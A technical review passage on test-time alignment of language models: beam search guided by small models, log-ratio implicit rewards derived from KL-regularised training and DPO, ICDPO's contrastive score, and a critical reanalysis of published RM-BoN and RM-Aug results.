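RM-Aug keeps one partial response at a time, while *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps W. Its algorithm, chunk-level beam search, samples K continuations of each partial response and keeps the W highest-scoring of the W × K results. At the end it returns the best complete response. With W = 2 and K = 2, for example, an opening that ranks second after the first block is kept, and its continuation can rank first after the next block. With W = 1, the loop is the same as in RM-Aug.

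Zhou and colleagues use a different score, the log-ratio between a small tuned model and the same model before tuning. Under certain assumptions, this score tracks the expected final reward of a partial response, unlike the plain likelihood. As in RM-BoN, the generator and the scoring models can use different vocabularies.

In their first experiments, versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters guided generators of up to 8 billion. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-N the same number of samples, 16 complete responses against W × K = 16 blocks at a time. Block-by-block search with five-token blocks clearly beat best-of-N on summaries. The best settings depended on the task:

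- For continuing film reviews in a positive tone, it was best to keep one partial response and sample 16 continuations of it, and shorter blocks did better.
- For summaries, it was best to keep eight partial responses with two continuations each, and blocks of intermediate length did better.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a positive tone requires only small changes of wording, so the score of a partial text reliably predicts the final score. A summary depends more on how its parts fit together, and keeping several versions probably helps the search avoid an early choice that looks good but leads to a poor summary.

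They also tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4-turbo compares each response with one of its own. The guides were pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that other developers had published. At best, the method raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small tuned models won only about 10% of comparisons when they wrote the responses themselves. Best-of-N with the same score improved the large models little or not at all.

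Zhou and colleagues also ran beam search without small models, steering each large model by its own probabilities, and found no obvious improvement over ordinary sampling. This counts against using plain likelihood as a guide. It doesn't test RM-Aug directly, because RM-Aug takes its probabilities from a different model than the one writing the response, but both methods use the same kind of score.

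The blocks for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct were 100 tokens long. A commercial service typically keeps nothing between requests, so it has to process the prompt and the partial response again for every block, and short blocks would have been expensive. Even with a few choices per response, the search did significantly better than best-of-N.

### Trees of complete responses

Sharing beginnings can also save tokens when the scorer only works on complete responses. Suppose the generator writes two openings of 64 tokens and then four endings of 64 tokens for each. This produces eight complete responses using 640 tokens, while writing eight separate responses of the same length would take 1,024. The operator then scores only the complete responses, as in ordinary best-of-N. However, the candidates are less varied because they share two openings.

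A tree can also supply the missing estimate of how an opening will end. The software has the base model finish the response from each candidate block, then scores the finished response instead of the block. In the illustration with four blocks and K = 4, finishing every candidate once would take 4 × (128 + 96 + 64 + 32) = 1,280 tokens, as many as ten whole responses, and a single ending gives a very noisy estimate. Monte Carlo tree search is a more elaborate version that spends more of its trial endings on the branches that have done well so far. Mudgal and colleagues chose not to look more than one block ahead because large models take so much compute to run.

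An operator who can use that many tokens should compare the tree with simply taking more samples. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Snell and colleagues that best-of-N overtakes beam search when the computational budget is large. The paper's own experiments also show how badly a scorer can do on partial text. They compare best-of-1,024 with two methods that steer the response while the model writes it. ARGS adds a reward model's score to the score of each possible next token. RE-Control adjusts the generator's internal state using a value function that its developers trained with 349,000 prompts. The table gives average rewards on two sets of human-preference data from UltraRM, a published reward model. Higher is better.

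| Data and generator | Best-of-1,024 | ARGS | RE-Control | AISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama-3-8B | −2.38 | −3.94 | −9.28 | −1.39 |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | −1.78 | −11.97 | −5.67 | −1.46 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3-8B | −2.62 | −9.27 | −7.54 | −2.45 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | −3.08 | −11.53 | −4.43 | −2.86 |

Kanai and colleagues attribute the low scores of ARGS to its use of a reward model built for whole responses to score single tokens. The comparison favours best-of-N, which had 1,024 responses to choose from while ARGS built only one, but the explanation is plausible. A chat model has learned to predict the next token from every partial response in its training data, so its probabilities for a fragment are at least well defined. A reward model trained only on complete responses also gives a number for a fragment, but its training did nothing to make that number meaningful.

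AISP, their own method, scores only complete responses. In each round it generates 32 responses, adding random noise to the vector from which the generator computes its next-token probabilities. It then shifts the centre of the noise towards the values that gave high scores, so later responses benefit from the scores of earlier ones. The 32 rounds again produce 1,024 responses in total. AISP requires access to the generator's internals, which commercial services do not give.

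AISP had a higher average reward than ordinary best-of-N in all twelve combinations of two reward models, three generators and two datasets. UltraRM measured these rewards, and AISP had also optimised against UltraRM in half of the combinations, so part of the gain may be a better fit to UltraRM's quirks. When GPT-4 compared the responses directly, AISP won more often in nine combinations, tied in two and narrowly lost in one. In one of the ties, with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM on HH-RLHF, each method won 41% of the comparisons despite AISP's higher reward.

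## Subtracting a reference model from the chat model's score

A chat model's likelihood for a whole response or a block depends on both how good the text is and how likely the model was to produce such text before preference training. The log-ratio score is meant to remove the second factor by subtracting the text's log-probability under a reference model, usually an earlier version of the chat model. The reason for subtracting comes from the objective that developers use in preference training.

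### What preference training does to probabilities

Developers who train a chat model by reinforcement learning want high rewards, but they also want the model to stay close to the one they started from, so that it keeps writing normal text. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. If π₀ is the starting model, π the model in training and r the reward, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

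where β sets the size of the penalty. A little algebra turns this into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Only the second term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is π* itself. It takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. In logarithms,

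$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Song and colleagues use this last equation to turn a trained model back into a scorer. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first. Z(x) differs between prompts, however, so a developer can't use the log-ratio to pick the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts.

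The equation for log π* shows why ranking by likelihood, as RM-BoN does, can select a worse answer. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 2, and β is 1. Training multiplies A's probability by 1 and B's by about 7.4, and after rescaling the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. A is still more likely, so RM-BoN would return it even though B has the higher reward. The log-ratios are −0.49 for A and 1.51 for B, so they differ by 2, the same as the rewards.

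The same thing can happen with responses of ordinary length:

| Reply | Log-probability, chat model | Log-probability, base model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | −20 | −18 | −2 |
| Specific | −45 | −60 | +15 |

The bland reply scores 25 points higher than the specific reply on likelihood. But the bland reply was already common before training, and training made it slightly less likely while making the specific reply far more likely. The specific reply therefore scores 17 points higher on the log-ratio. The operator doesn't need to know β to rank the replies, because β scales every score equally.

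The derivation uses the probability of the entire response, so the log-ratio has to be summed over tokens, not averaged. With plain likelihood, every extra token lowers the score. Summing is less of a problem here because each token adds a difference that can be positive or negative, but some length bias can remain. Text sampled from the base model is on average more probable under the base model than under the chat model, so its log-ratio tends to fall as it gets longer. If it falls by an average of 0.1 per token, a 100-token response scores 8 points lower on average than a 20-token one. For text sampled from the chat model, the log-ratio tends to rise with length instead. If the chat model were exactly optimal, these differences would reflect real differences in reward, but with an actual chat model they may only reflect that the two models write differently.

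### The value of an opening

RM-Aug had the further problem that a likely opening need not lead to a good ending. For an exactly optimal chat model, the log-ratio solves this too. Adding up π* over all the ways z in which an opening could continue gives

$$\pi^*(y_{\le t} \mid x) = \pi_0(y_{\le t} \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,\, y_{\le t},\, z)/\beta}\big]}{Z(x)}$$

Now define the value of an opening as

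$$V^*(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,\, y_{\le t},\, z)/\beta}\big]$$

With no text written yet, this value is β log Z(x), which can be called V*(x). Taking logarithms, the log-ratio of an opening becomes a difference between two values:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = V^*(x, y_{\le t}) - V^*(x)$$

So the log-ratio of a partial response measures how much the outlook has improved since the prompt, and the candidate block with the highest log-ratio has the best outlook. This is the justification for Zhou and colleagues' chunk-level beam search.

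V* differs from the average reward that a prefix scorer in controlled decoding learns. Suppose the base model continues opening A ten times and gets a reward of 0 nine times and 10 once, while opening B always gets 2. The average reward is 1 for A and 2 for B, but with β = 1, V* is about 7.7 for A and 2 for B. V* is the expected reward, minus the penalty, when the tuned model writes the rest, and the tuned model would nearly always find A's good ending. If the base model writes the rest without any selection, B is the better choice. With selection, the better choice depends on the scorer. Perfect selection among four endings would raise A's average reward to about 3.4, making A better, but a scorer that often misses the good ending would leave A's average closer to 1.

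### The reward inside a DPO model

Direct preference optimisation puts the equation for r to work in training. In the loss for an ordinary reward model, it replaces each score with β times the log-ratio. Z(x) cancels, and for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

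Developers can then train the chat model directly on the preference pairs. This also gives them a scorer, because training fits the log-ratio to human choices just as it would fit a reward model's output. Researchers call β times this log-ratio the model's implicit reward.

Any two language models have an implicit reward, however the chat model was trained. Defining r as β log(π/π₀) makes Z(x) equal 1 and π the exact optimum for that r. Because this is true of any pair of models, the algebra can't show that an implicit reward is a good one. Its quality depends on whether the differences between the two models are the ones people care about, and only tests can show that.

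### One model with and without examples

The log-ratio needs two models, and an operator who has only a base model has no tuned version to compare it with. ICDPO gets around this by using the base model twice. With a few example dialogues (the demonstrations d) in the prompt, the base model stands in for the tuned model. Without them it is the reference. The score, which Song and colleagues call the contrastive score, is

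$$S(d, x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid d, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

In the default setting, the base model is given two demonstrations and the prompt, generates three responses, and returns the one with the highest S. If one response has a log-probability of −30 with the demonstrations and −42 without them, its S is +12. Another with −25 and −28 has an S of only +3, although it is more likely than the first when the demonstrations are present. The first term is already computed during generation, so only the second requires another pass through the model.

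To justify treating the prompted model as a tuned one, Song and colleagues cite work on how attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, responds to examples. In a simplified attention layer, examples add a term to the output that has the same form as a change in the layer's weights, as if the model had been trained briefly. The simplification omits the softmax, which the real attention layers in these models include. Even an actual change in weights would not necessarily be the one that maximises reward under a KL penalty, so this is an analogy and not a proof that S measures preference.

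In the experiments, choosing among the three responses by S instead of at random raised the average reward by 5 to 7.5 points on each of the three base models when LLaMA2-chat had written the demonstrations. The subtraction also matters, since rankings by the first term alone agreed with GPT-4's much less than rankings by S did.

S rewards whatever the demonstrations have in common, though, including their length and tone. A second version of the score replaces the bare prompt with one containing bad examples:

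$$\hat{S}(d^+, d^-, x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid d^+, x) - \log \pi(y \mid d^-, x)$$

Here d⁺ contains responses that people chose and d⁻ contains responses that they rejected. Features that the good and bad examples share, such as the layout of a dialogue, now raise both terms and largely cancel. The two prompts also have different instructions. One asks for a polite, harmless, helpful and honest response, and the other asks for an "offensive/harmful/helpless/misleading" one. Any advantage of Ŝ over S could therefore come from the instructions, the examples or both, and Song and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

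The contrast depends on the quality of the examples. When Song and colleagues used responses from the original HH-RLHF dialogues, many of which were poor, choosing demonstrations that closely resembled the user's prompt lowered the results on all three base models. With better responses from LLaMA2-chat, the same step improved the results. They think the original chosen and rejected responses differed too little in quality for the score to separate good responses from bad, and that closely matched examples made this problem worse.

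### Selecting from a DPO-tuned model

DPO produces an actual tuned model, which allows a more direct test of the log-ratio. In the 2024 version of their paper, Song and colleagues tuned the three base models with DPO, then chose among responses using S, with the DPO model as the first term and the initial model as the second. They repeated this with preference data built from GPT-3.5-turbo's responses. The figures are average scores from a separate reward model.

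| Source of the better responses | Method | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat | DPO | 43.02 | 68.34 | 69.26 |
| LLaMA2-chat | DPO with S | 48.11 | 71.62 | 71.84 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | DPO | 30.88 | 95.00 | 86.61 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | DPO with S | 40.15 | 95.58 | 90.73 |

Selection helped in all six cases, by 0.6 to 9.3 points. The weakest model gained the most with either dataset, perhaps because its responses varied more in quality. A random choice wouldn't change the average, so the log-ratio evidently carries some information about quality. But the table doesn't include selection by plain likelihood, so it can't show that the subtraction was necessary.

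In this experiment, Song and colleagues used the n-th root of each probability, a length correction that departs from the derivation. The 2025 published version keeps the results for DPO and omits those with S.

### Which reference to subtract

In the derivation, π₀ is the model from which preference training began. For most chat models that is not the base model. Developers usually first train the base model on written examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and only then on preferences. An operator who can download just the base model and the finished chat model has to use the wrong reference. The log-ratio against the base model is the sum of two log-ratios, one for each stage of training:

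$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}}{\pi_{\text{sft}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{sft}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose two responses both have a log-probability of −40 under the chat model.

| Response | After supervised fine-tuning | Base model | Log-ratio, right reference | Log-ratio, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −42 | −60 | 2 | 20 |
| B | −46 | −50 | 6 | 10 |

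Preference training favoured B, but an operator who subtracts the base model's score picks A because it looks more like the written examples. A isn't necessarily a bad choice, since those examples were supposed to be good answers, but the grounds for choosing it differ from those in the derivation.

Even with the right reference, the log-ratio reflects every change made by training. Chat models use bulleted lists far more than base models. If the token that opens a list has a probability of 0.001 under the reference and 0.1 under the chat model, that token adds 4.6 to the score, even if the list doesn't help the reader.

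The log-ratio can also be too high for very unlikely text. A string of nonsense with a log-probability of −300 under the reference and −280 under the chat model has a log-ratio of +20, higher than either reply in the first example, though training does little to make either model's estimates of such small probabilities accurate. The chat model's log-probability alone would give the string a very low score. In best-of-N, the generator seldom writes nonsense, which provides some protection, but this protection weakens as the number of samples grows.

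### How well implicit rewards rank responses

In tests on existing pairs of responses, the implicit reward looks about as good as a trained reward model. *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained both kinds of scorer on five sets of preference data, starting from Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), base Mistral-7B and instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Averaged over the five sets, the implicit reward agreed with the recorded preference on 69%, 70% and 76% of pairs. It was within about three percentage points of the ordinary reward model each time, and ahead of it on both versions of Mistral.

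Best-of-N gave a different result. Liu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from Phi-2 and eight from the tuned Mistral, and had GPT-4-turbo rank them. The implicit reward picked GPT-4-turbo's top-ranked response 22.9% of the time with Phi-2 and 12.8% with Mistral, compared with 25% and 12.5% for random choice. It was the worst of the scorers they compared. The ordinary reward model was not much better, at 27.4% and 16.0%.

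Part of the explanation is that two of the five datasets mostly train a scorer to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, and nearly all the generators' responses were harmless. Without those two datasets, the implicit reward did beat chance, but by less than 1.5 points. Responses from one model also resemble each other far more than the two responses in a typical preference pair do, so a scorer that does well on pairs by detecting large differences can still be useless for choosing among similar candidates.

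Liu and colleagues also tested each scorer on data unlike its training set. The differences in their table imply that implicit rewards trained on one set of helpful dialogues agreed with the correct answer on only 14% to 19% of outside chat comparisons, far below chance, although they describe nearly all the implicit reward results as close to 50%. A score that is wrong that often must be following some feature of the text that is negatively correlated with quality in the new data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the score is biased towards the model's own style and so misjudges responses of unusual length or vocabulary. A summed log-ratio that falls with length would also produce this pattern if the better responses in the outside data were longer, but they did not test this.

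These results are hard to reconcile with the gains from S on DPO-tuned models. The two experiments used different data and different judges, and Song and colleagues normalised by length, while the formula in *HAF-RM* does not. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, HAF, gives one model two outputs, token probabilities and a reward, and trains them together with the DPO loss and the reward-model loss. The reward output picked the response GPT-4-turbo preferred 33.8% of the time with Phi-2 and 18.2% with Mistral, more often than either of the others. Training the token probabilities on preferences apparently helped the reward output, even though the probabilities themselves made a poor score.

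Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the cause more closely in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They trained each of six models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, twice on the same preference data with the same form of loss, once as an implicit reward and once as an ordinary reward model. The accuracies below are averages for models trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences.

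| Test responses | Implicit reward | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| The same, paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |

The implicit reward did worse on familiar material and better in new domains. Razin and colleagues trace its weakness to how much it depends on particular words. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, where sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. An implicit reward rises only when particular tokens become more probable. Since the probabilities at each position add up to 1, making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, even though either word would fit.

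They showed this in a small experiment. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training data preferred answers ending in "yes" or "sure" to answers ending in "no" or "never". On new prompts with the same answers, the ordinary reward model and the implicit reward were both always right. When the preferred answers were changed to "certainly" or "absolutely" and the rejected ones to "not really" or "nope", the ordinary reward model was still always right, but the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time because training had pushed its scores for these paraphrases in the wrong direction.

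Best-of-N candidates often put similar content in different words, so this weakness could matter a good deal for selection. It may be smaller in a chat model trained on many more preferences than Razin and colleagues used, since the training pairs would include a wider range of words.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the gap. The first is that an implicit reward must learn to generate good answers before it can recognise them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a correct route. A log-ratio scorer can therefore, in principle, judge responses it could not have produced. The second explanation is that the reference model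 causes the gap, but the gap remained when they left the reference model out.

### The case for plain likelihood

Subtracting a reference makes sense if the popularity of a text before preference training is no guide to its quality. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. They treat the people who wrote the training text as experts whose choices reveal what they value, and use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour. If the experts maximise their reward plus a bonus for varied choices, the inferred reward of a whole response is

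$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

where α is the size of the bonus. V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it plays no part in ranking. What remains is the likelihood score, with no reference model, and Li and colleagues argue that it can come from a base model as well as from a fine-tuned one.

This formula is the earlier one with a reference that gives every response the same probability. Such a reference is possible because Li and colleagues pad all responses to the same length, and subtracting it shifts every score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. The two derivations differ only in what they treat as the starting point. The KL version removes the frequencies learned in pretraining as background, while Li and colleagues treat them as evidence, so that a response that is frequent in the training data deserves a higher reward. That is plausible for a model trained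 on carefully chosen answers, but less so for one trained on web text, where a popular misconception can be more frequent than its correction.

Li and colleagues prove that the inferred reward gives nearly the right preferences when the model's token probabilities are close enough to the experts'. The error in the probability that one response is better than another is at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response and ε is the largest gap between the model's and the experts' log-probabilities for any token in any context. Since this error can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound for α = 1 and 100 tokens is informative only if ε is below 0.02, which means that the model's probability for every token must be within about 2% of the experts'. No real model is likely to be that accurate on rare words, so the theorem guarantees little for responses of normal length.

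Li and colleagues also report experiments in which their reward beat chat models acting as judges and could surpass trained reward models, whereas Stiennon and colleagues got poor results from scoring summaries by log-probability. But besides likelihood scoring, Li and colleagues' method covers asking the model whether a finished response is correct and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Razin and colleagues also trained scorers of this kind and found that they handled paraphrases about as well as ordinary reward models, while implicit rewards did worse. So good results from using the probability of "Yes" aren't evidence that the probability of the response itself works well as a score.

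## What the experiments with RM-BoN and RM-Aug found

Song and colleagues ran RM-BoN and RM-Aug as baselines for ICDPO, and ICDPO beat both by a wide margin. The baselines usually improved on a base model's unaided responses. But they chose among responses written from the prompt alone, while ICDPO's base model also had two example dialogues to imitate, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the scorer from the quality of the candidates.

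### Scores from a separate reward model

The main test used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose between two responses. One part tests harmlessness and the other helpfulness. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the final responses. The methods did not use this model to choose responses, so they could not raise their scores just by fitting its quirks.

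The table gives the mean of the harmless and helpful averages. "Zero-shot" means the base model answered the prompt with no examples and no selection.

| Method | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | −36.54 | −30.72 | −11.82 |
| RM-BoN | −31.04 | −22.82 | 0.52 |
| RM-Aug | −27.66 | −24.61 | 3.32 |
| ICDPO | 25.56 | 62.27 | 68.81 |

Zero has no special meaning on this scale. The responses that came with the dataset averaged −11.70, about the same as zero-shot Mistral, and LLaMA2-chat scored 83.57 answering the prompts itself. By these scores, RM-BoN moved LLaMA about 5% of the way from its zero-shot score to LLaMA2-chat's score, LLaMA-2 about 7% and Mistral about 13%.

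In the totals, every method improved notably on zero-shot, as Song and colleagues write, but the results for the two parts of the dataset are very different.

| Generator and part | Zero-shot | RM-BoN | RM-Aug |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, harmless | 4.47 | −1.47 | 5.06 |
| LLaMA-2, harmless | 6.25 | 2.90 | 2.92 |
| Mistral, harmless | 9.59 | 7.16 | 13.65 |
| LLaMA, helpful | −77.53 | −60.60 | −60.35 |
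| LLaMA-2, helpful | −67.67 | −48.53 | −52.12 |
| Mistral, helpful | −33.22 | −6.11 | −7.00 |

RM-BoN made all three models less harmless by this measure, and all of its gain came from the helpful part. This is odd, because LLaMA2-chat's own responses scored 105.97 on the harmless part. The result also contradicts the expectation that RM-Aug would do best on harmful requests, where the opening words largely determine the response.

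A likely explanation is that the base models rarely refused, so LLaMA2-chat seldom had a refusal to select. If a base model refuses a harmful request 2% of the time, three samples will include a refusal for only about 6% of such requests. For the rest, LLaMA2-chat has to rank responses that it would almost never give itself, and it may well rank the most fluent harmful answer first. Song and colleagues did not investigate this.

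The 2024 version of the paper uses a second dataset, SyntheticGPT, with about 33,100 instruction-following examples. Song and colleagues split it into training and test sets themselves and used the same reward model.

| Method | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | −121.85 | −101.01 | 34.75 |
| RM-BoN | −97.38 | −70.08 | 88.00 |
| RM-Aug | −95.63 | −77.14 | 84.48 |
| ICDPO | 49.82 | 100.41 | 113.67 |

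LLaMA2-chat scored 120.31 here, and the dataset's responses scored 74.04. With Mistral as the generator, RM-BoN beat the dataset's responses and closed 62% of the gap to LLaMA2-chat, by far its best result. It closed only 10% of the gap with LLaMA and 14% with LLaMA-2.

On both datasets, RM-BoN helped LLaMA least and Mistral most, and better generators gained more. This suggests that LLaMA2-chat's shared origin with LLaMA-2 did not matter much, since LLaMA-2 should otherwise have gained the most.

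### Comparisons judged by GPT-4

GPT-4 was the judge on AlpacaEval, and the figures are length-corrected win rates. This table also includes RAIN, the baseline that rewinds, and URIAL, which puts a fixed, hand-written set of instructions and examples before every prompt.

| Method | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-BoN | 1.58 | 6.31 | 17.14 |
| RM-Aug | 2.29 | 6.20 | 18.51 |
| URIAL | 5.38 | 6.95 | 21.90 |
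| RAIN | 6.81 | 16.27 | 26.32 |
| ICDPO | 10.00 | 18.66 | 26.53 |

The table has no zero-shot row, so it can't show whether RM-BoN and RM-Aug helped on these prompts. URIAL, which has no scorer, beat both methods on every model in the table.

The margins were much smaller on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. Song and colleagues thought the usual reference, GPT-4, was too strong for base models, so they used responses from LLaMA-3-8B-instruct instead. No method scored above 8 even against this weaker reference.

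| Method | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-BoN | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| RM-Aug | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| URIAL | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| RAIN | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| ICDPO | 1.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

With LLaMA and LLaMA-2, ICDPO led RAIN by 0.1 points, which is less than one prompt in 500. The paper reports ICDPO's lead over the best baseline on Mistral as 2.8 points, but the difference between the scores is 1.8.

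On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 compared 200 responses from each method with the dataset's human-chosen responses, with each pair presented in both orders. The methods that put examples in the prompt again did better than RM-BoN and RM-Aug. In another test on 800 HH-RLHF prompts, ICDPO outperformed URIAL and RAIN.

Neither baseline was clearly better. Across four benchmarks and three generators, RM-Aug scored higher in seven of the twelve comparisons. It scored higher on all four benchmarks with LLaMA, the weakest generator, but on only one with LLaMA-2. Discarding bad openings early may matter more when the generator often makes mistakes, but twelve comparisons with mostly small margins are weak evidence for that.

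### Better candidates or better choices

ICDPO improves on zero-shot by putting demonstrations in the prompt and then using the contrastive score S to select a response. Song and colleagues also tested the demonstrations without this selection, taking one of three responses at random. This method, which they call in-context learning (ICL), scored 18.09, 56.97 and 63.73 on HH-RLHF.

Subtracting the averages from one another separates the two effects. The differences below were calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

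| Change in average score | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, added to zero-shot | 54.63 | 87.69 | 75.55 |
| Selection by S, added to demonstrations | 7.47 | 5.30 | 5.08 |
| Selection by RM-BoN, added to zero-shot | 5.50 | 7.90 | 12.34 |

Demonstrations account for 88% to 94% of ICDPO's improvement over zero-shot. Selection adds a similar, modest amount in both methods, and with two of the three generators, RM-BoN's selection adds more than S does. The totals on HH-RLHF therefore mostly reflect the difference between base models with and without demonstrations, and provide little evidence about whether S is a better scorer than LLaMA2-chat.

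The selection gains are small enough that noise could matter. Song and colleagues tested both drawing one of three responses at random and generating a single response with demonstrations, which allows a rough check. The two procedures should have the same average, and their results differed by 0.80, 1.79 and 0.07 points. The gains from selection are clearly larger than these differences, but the gaps of 1.8 to 3.4 points between RM-BoN and RM-Aug are less certain.

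A difference in the number of candidates could not explain the gap. If scores follow a bell curve and the scorer is equally accurate at any N, going from 3 to 64 candidates multiplies the gain from selection by about 2.8. If RM-BoN used three candidates, using 64 would have raised its gains to about 15, 22 and 34 points, still far less than the gains from the demonstrations. If it used more than three, increasing the number to 64 would have helped less.

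A difference in decoding is harder to rule out. ICDPO sampled with top-p set to 0.8, so it drew each token only from the most probable ones that together make up 80% of the probability. Song and colleagues don't give the settings for zero-shot or RM-BoN. If the zero-shot responses came from always taking the most probable token, some of RM-BoN's apparent gain could come from switching to random sampling. They found that this choice made little difference with demonstrations in the prompt, but a base model without examples is more prone to repeating itself.

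The gain from demonstrations also has more than one source. ICDPO's prompt includes an instruction as well as examples, and the examples show the model where a response should end. Without this prompt, a base model may keep going and write the user's next question. Some of the 55 to 88 points may therefore come from following the conversation format, which a few lines of code could partly achieve.

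Results with weaker demonstrations are a check on this reading. When Song and colleagues took the examples from the original HH-RLHF dialogues instead of from LLaMA2-chat, ICDPO scored −19.97 with LLaMA, −16.05 with LLaMA-2 and −12.40 with Mistral. It still beat RM-BoN by 11 and 7 points with the first two models, but was 13 points behind with Mistral. S also depends on the demonstrations, so both steps got worse, but ICDPO's scores fell by 45 to 81 points, far more than the 5 to 7 points that S had been adding.

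### The same pattern with larger generators

Song's next paper, *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025), moves to base models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. It again uses best-of-N as a baseline, this time with ArmoRM, a trained reward model, scoring the responses. The HH-RLHF figures are the percentage of responses that another reward model preferred to a reference response. GPT-4 graded the responses on MT-Bench, which tests conversations with several turns.

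| Test and generator | Base model | Best-of-N | URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3-70B | 60.35 | 62.70 | 87.37 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.1-70B | 58.08 | 65.49 | 84.21 |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma-2-27B | 47.06 | 51.54 | 91.56 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-3-70B | 5.25 | 6.28 | 6.04 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B | 6.14 | 6.93 | 5.61 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma-2-27B | 6.34 | 7.04 | 6.38 |

On HH-RLHF, selection with a purpose-built scorer again gained only 2 to 7 points, while URIAL's fixed prompt gained 26 to 45. So the small gains in the earlier paper weren't simply due to using a chat model's probabilities. On MT-Bench, however, best-of-N beat URIAL with all three generators. The paper attributes this to base models already having some ability to handle multi-turn conversations, which a good reward model brings out.

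A preliminary experiment in *Well Begun is Half Done* suggests why good responses are scarce among a base model's samples. For more than 700 prompts, it compared the first 100 tokens of a well-aligned response with nine openings written by the base model. The well-aligned opening ranked only in the middle of the ten by probability under the base model, although it was valuable for getting a highly rated full response. After this opening, the text that followed became much easier for the base model to predict, with most of the change in the first few tokens.

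When the generator seldom writes a particular opening, it takes many samples to get one. Including an example in the prompt makes such openings common. If refusals of harmful requests rise from 2% to 50% of samples, the chance that at least one of three samples is a refusal rises from 6% to 88%.

### How LLaMA2-chat ranked three candidates

Song and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the scorers by giving each of them the same candidates. For each of 200 prompts, they had the base model write three responses with demonstrations in the prompt, then asked GPT-4 and each scorer to rank the three. They did this once with randomly chosen demonstrations and once with demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the prompt.

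The measure was the mean reciprocal rank. In its usual form, a scorer gets 1 for a prompt if it ranks first the response GPT-4 ranked best, 1/2 if it ranks that response second and 1/3 if it ranks it third, and these scores are averaged over prompts. A scorer that puts GPT-4's top response first half of the time, second 30% of the time and third 20% of the time would get 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.72. Ranking three responses at random gives 0.61 on average, so better-than-random scores fall in the narrow range between 0.61 and 1.

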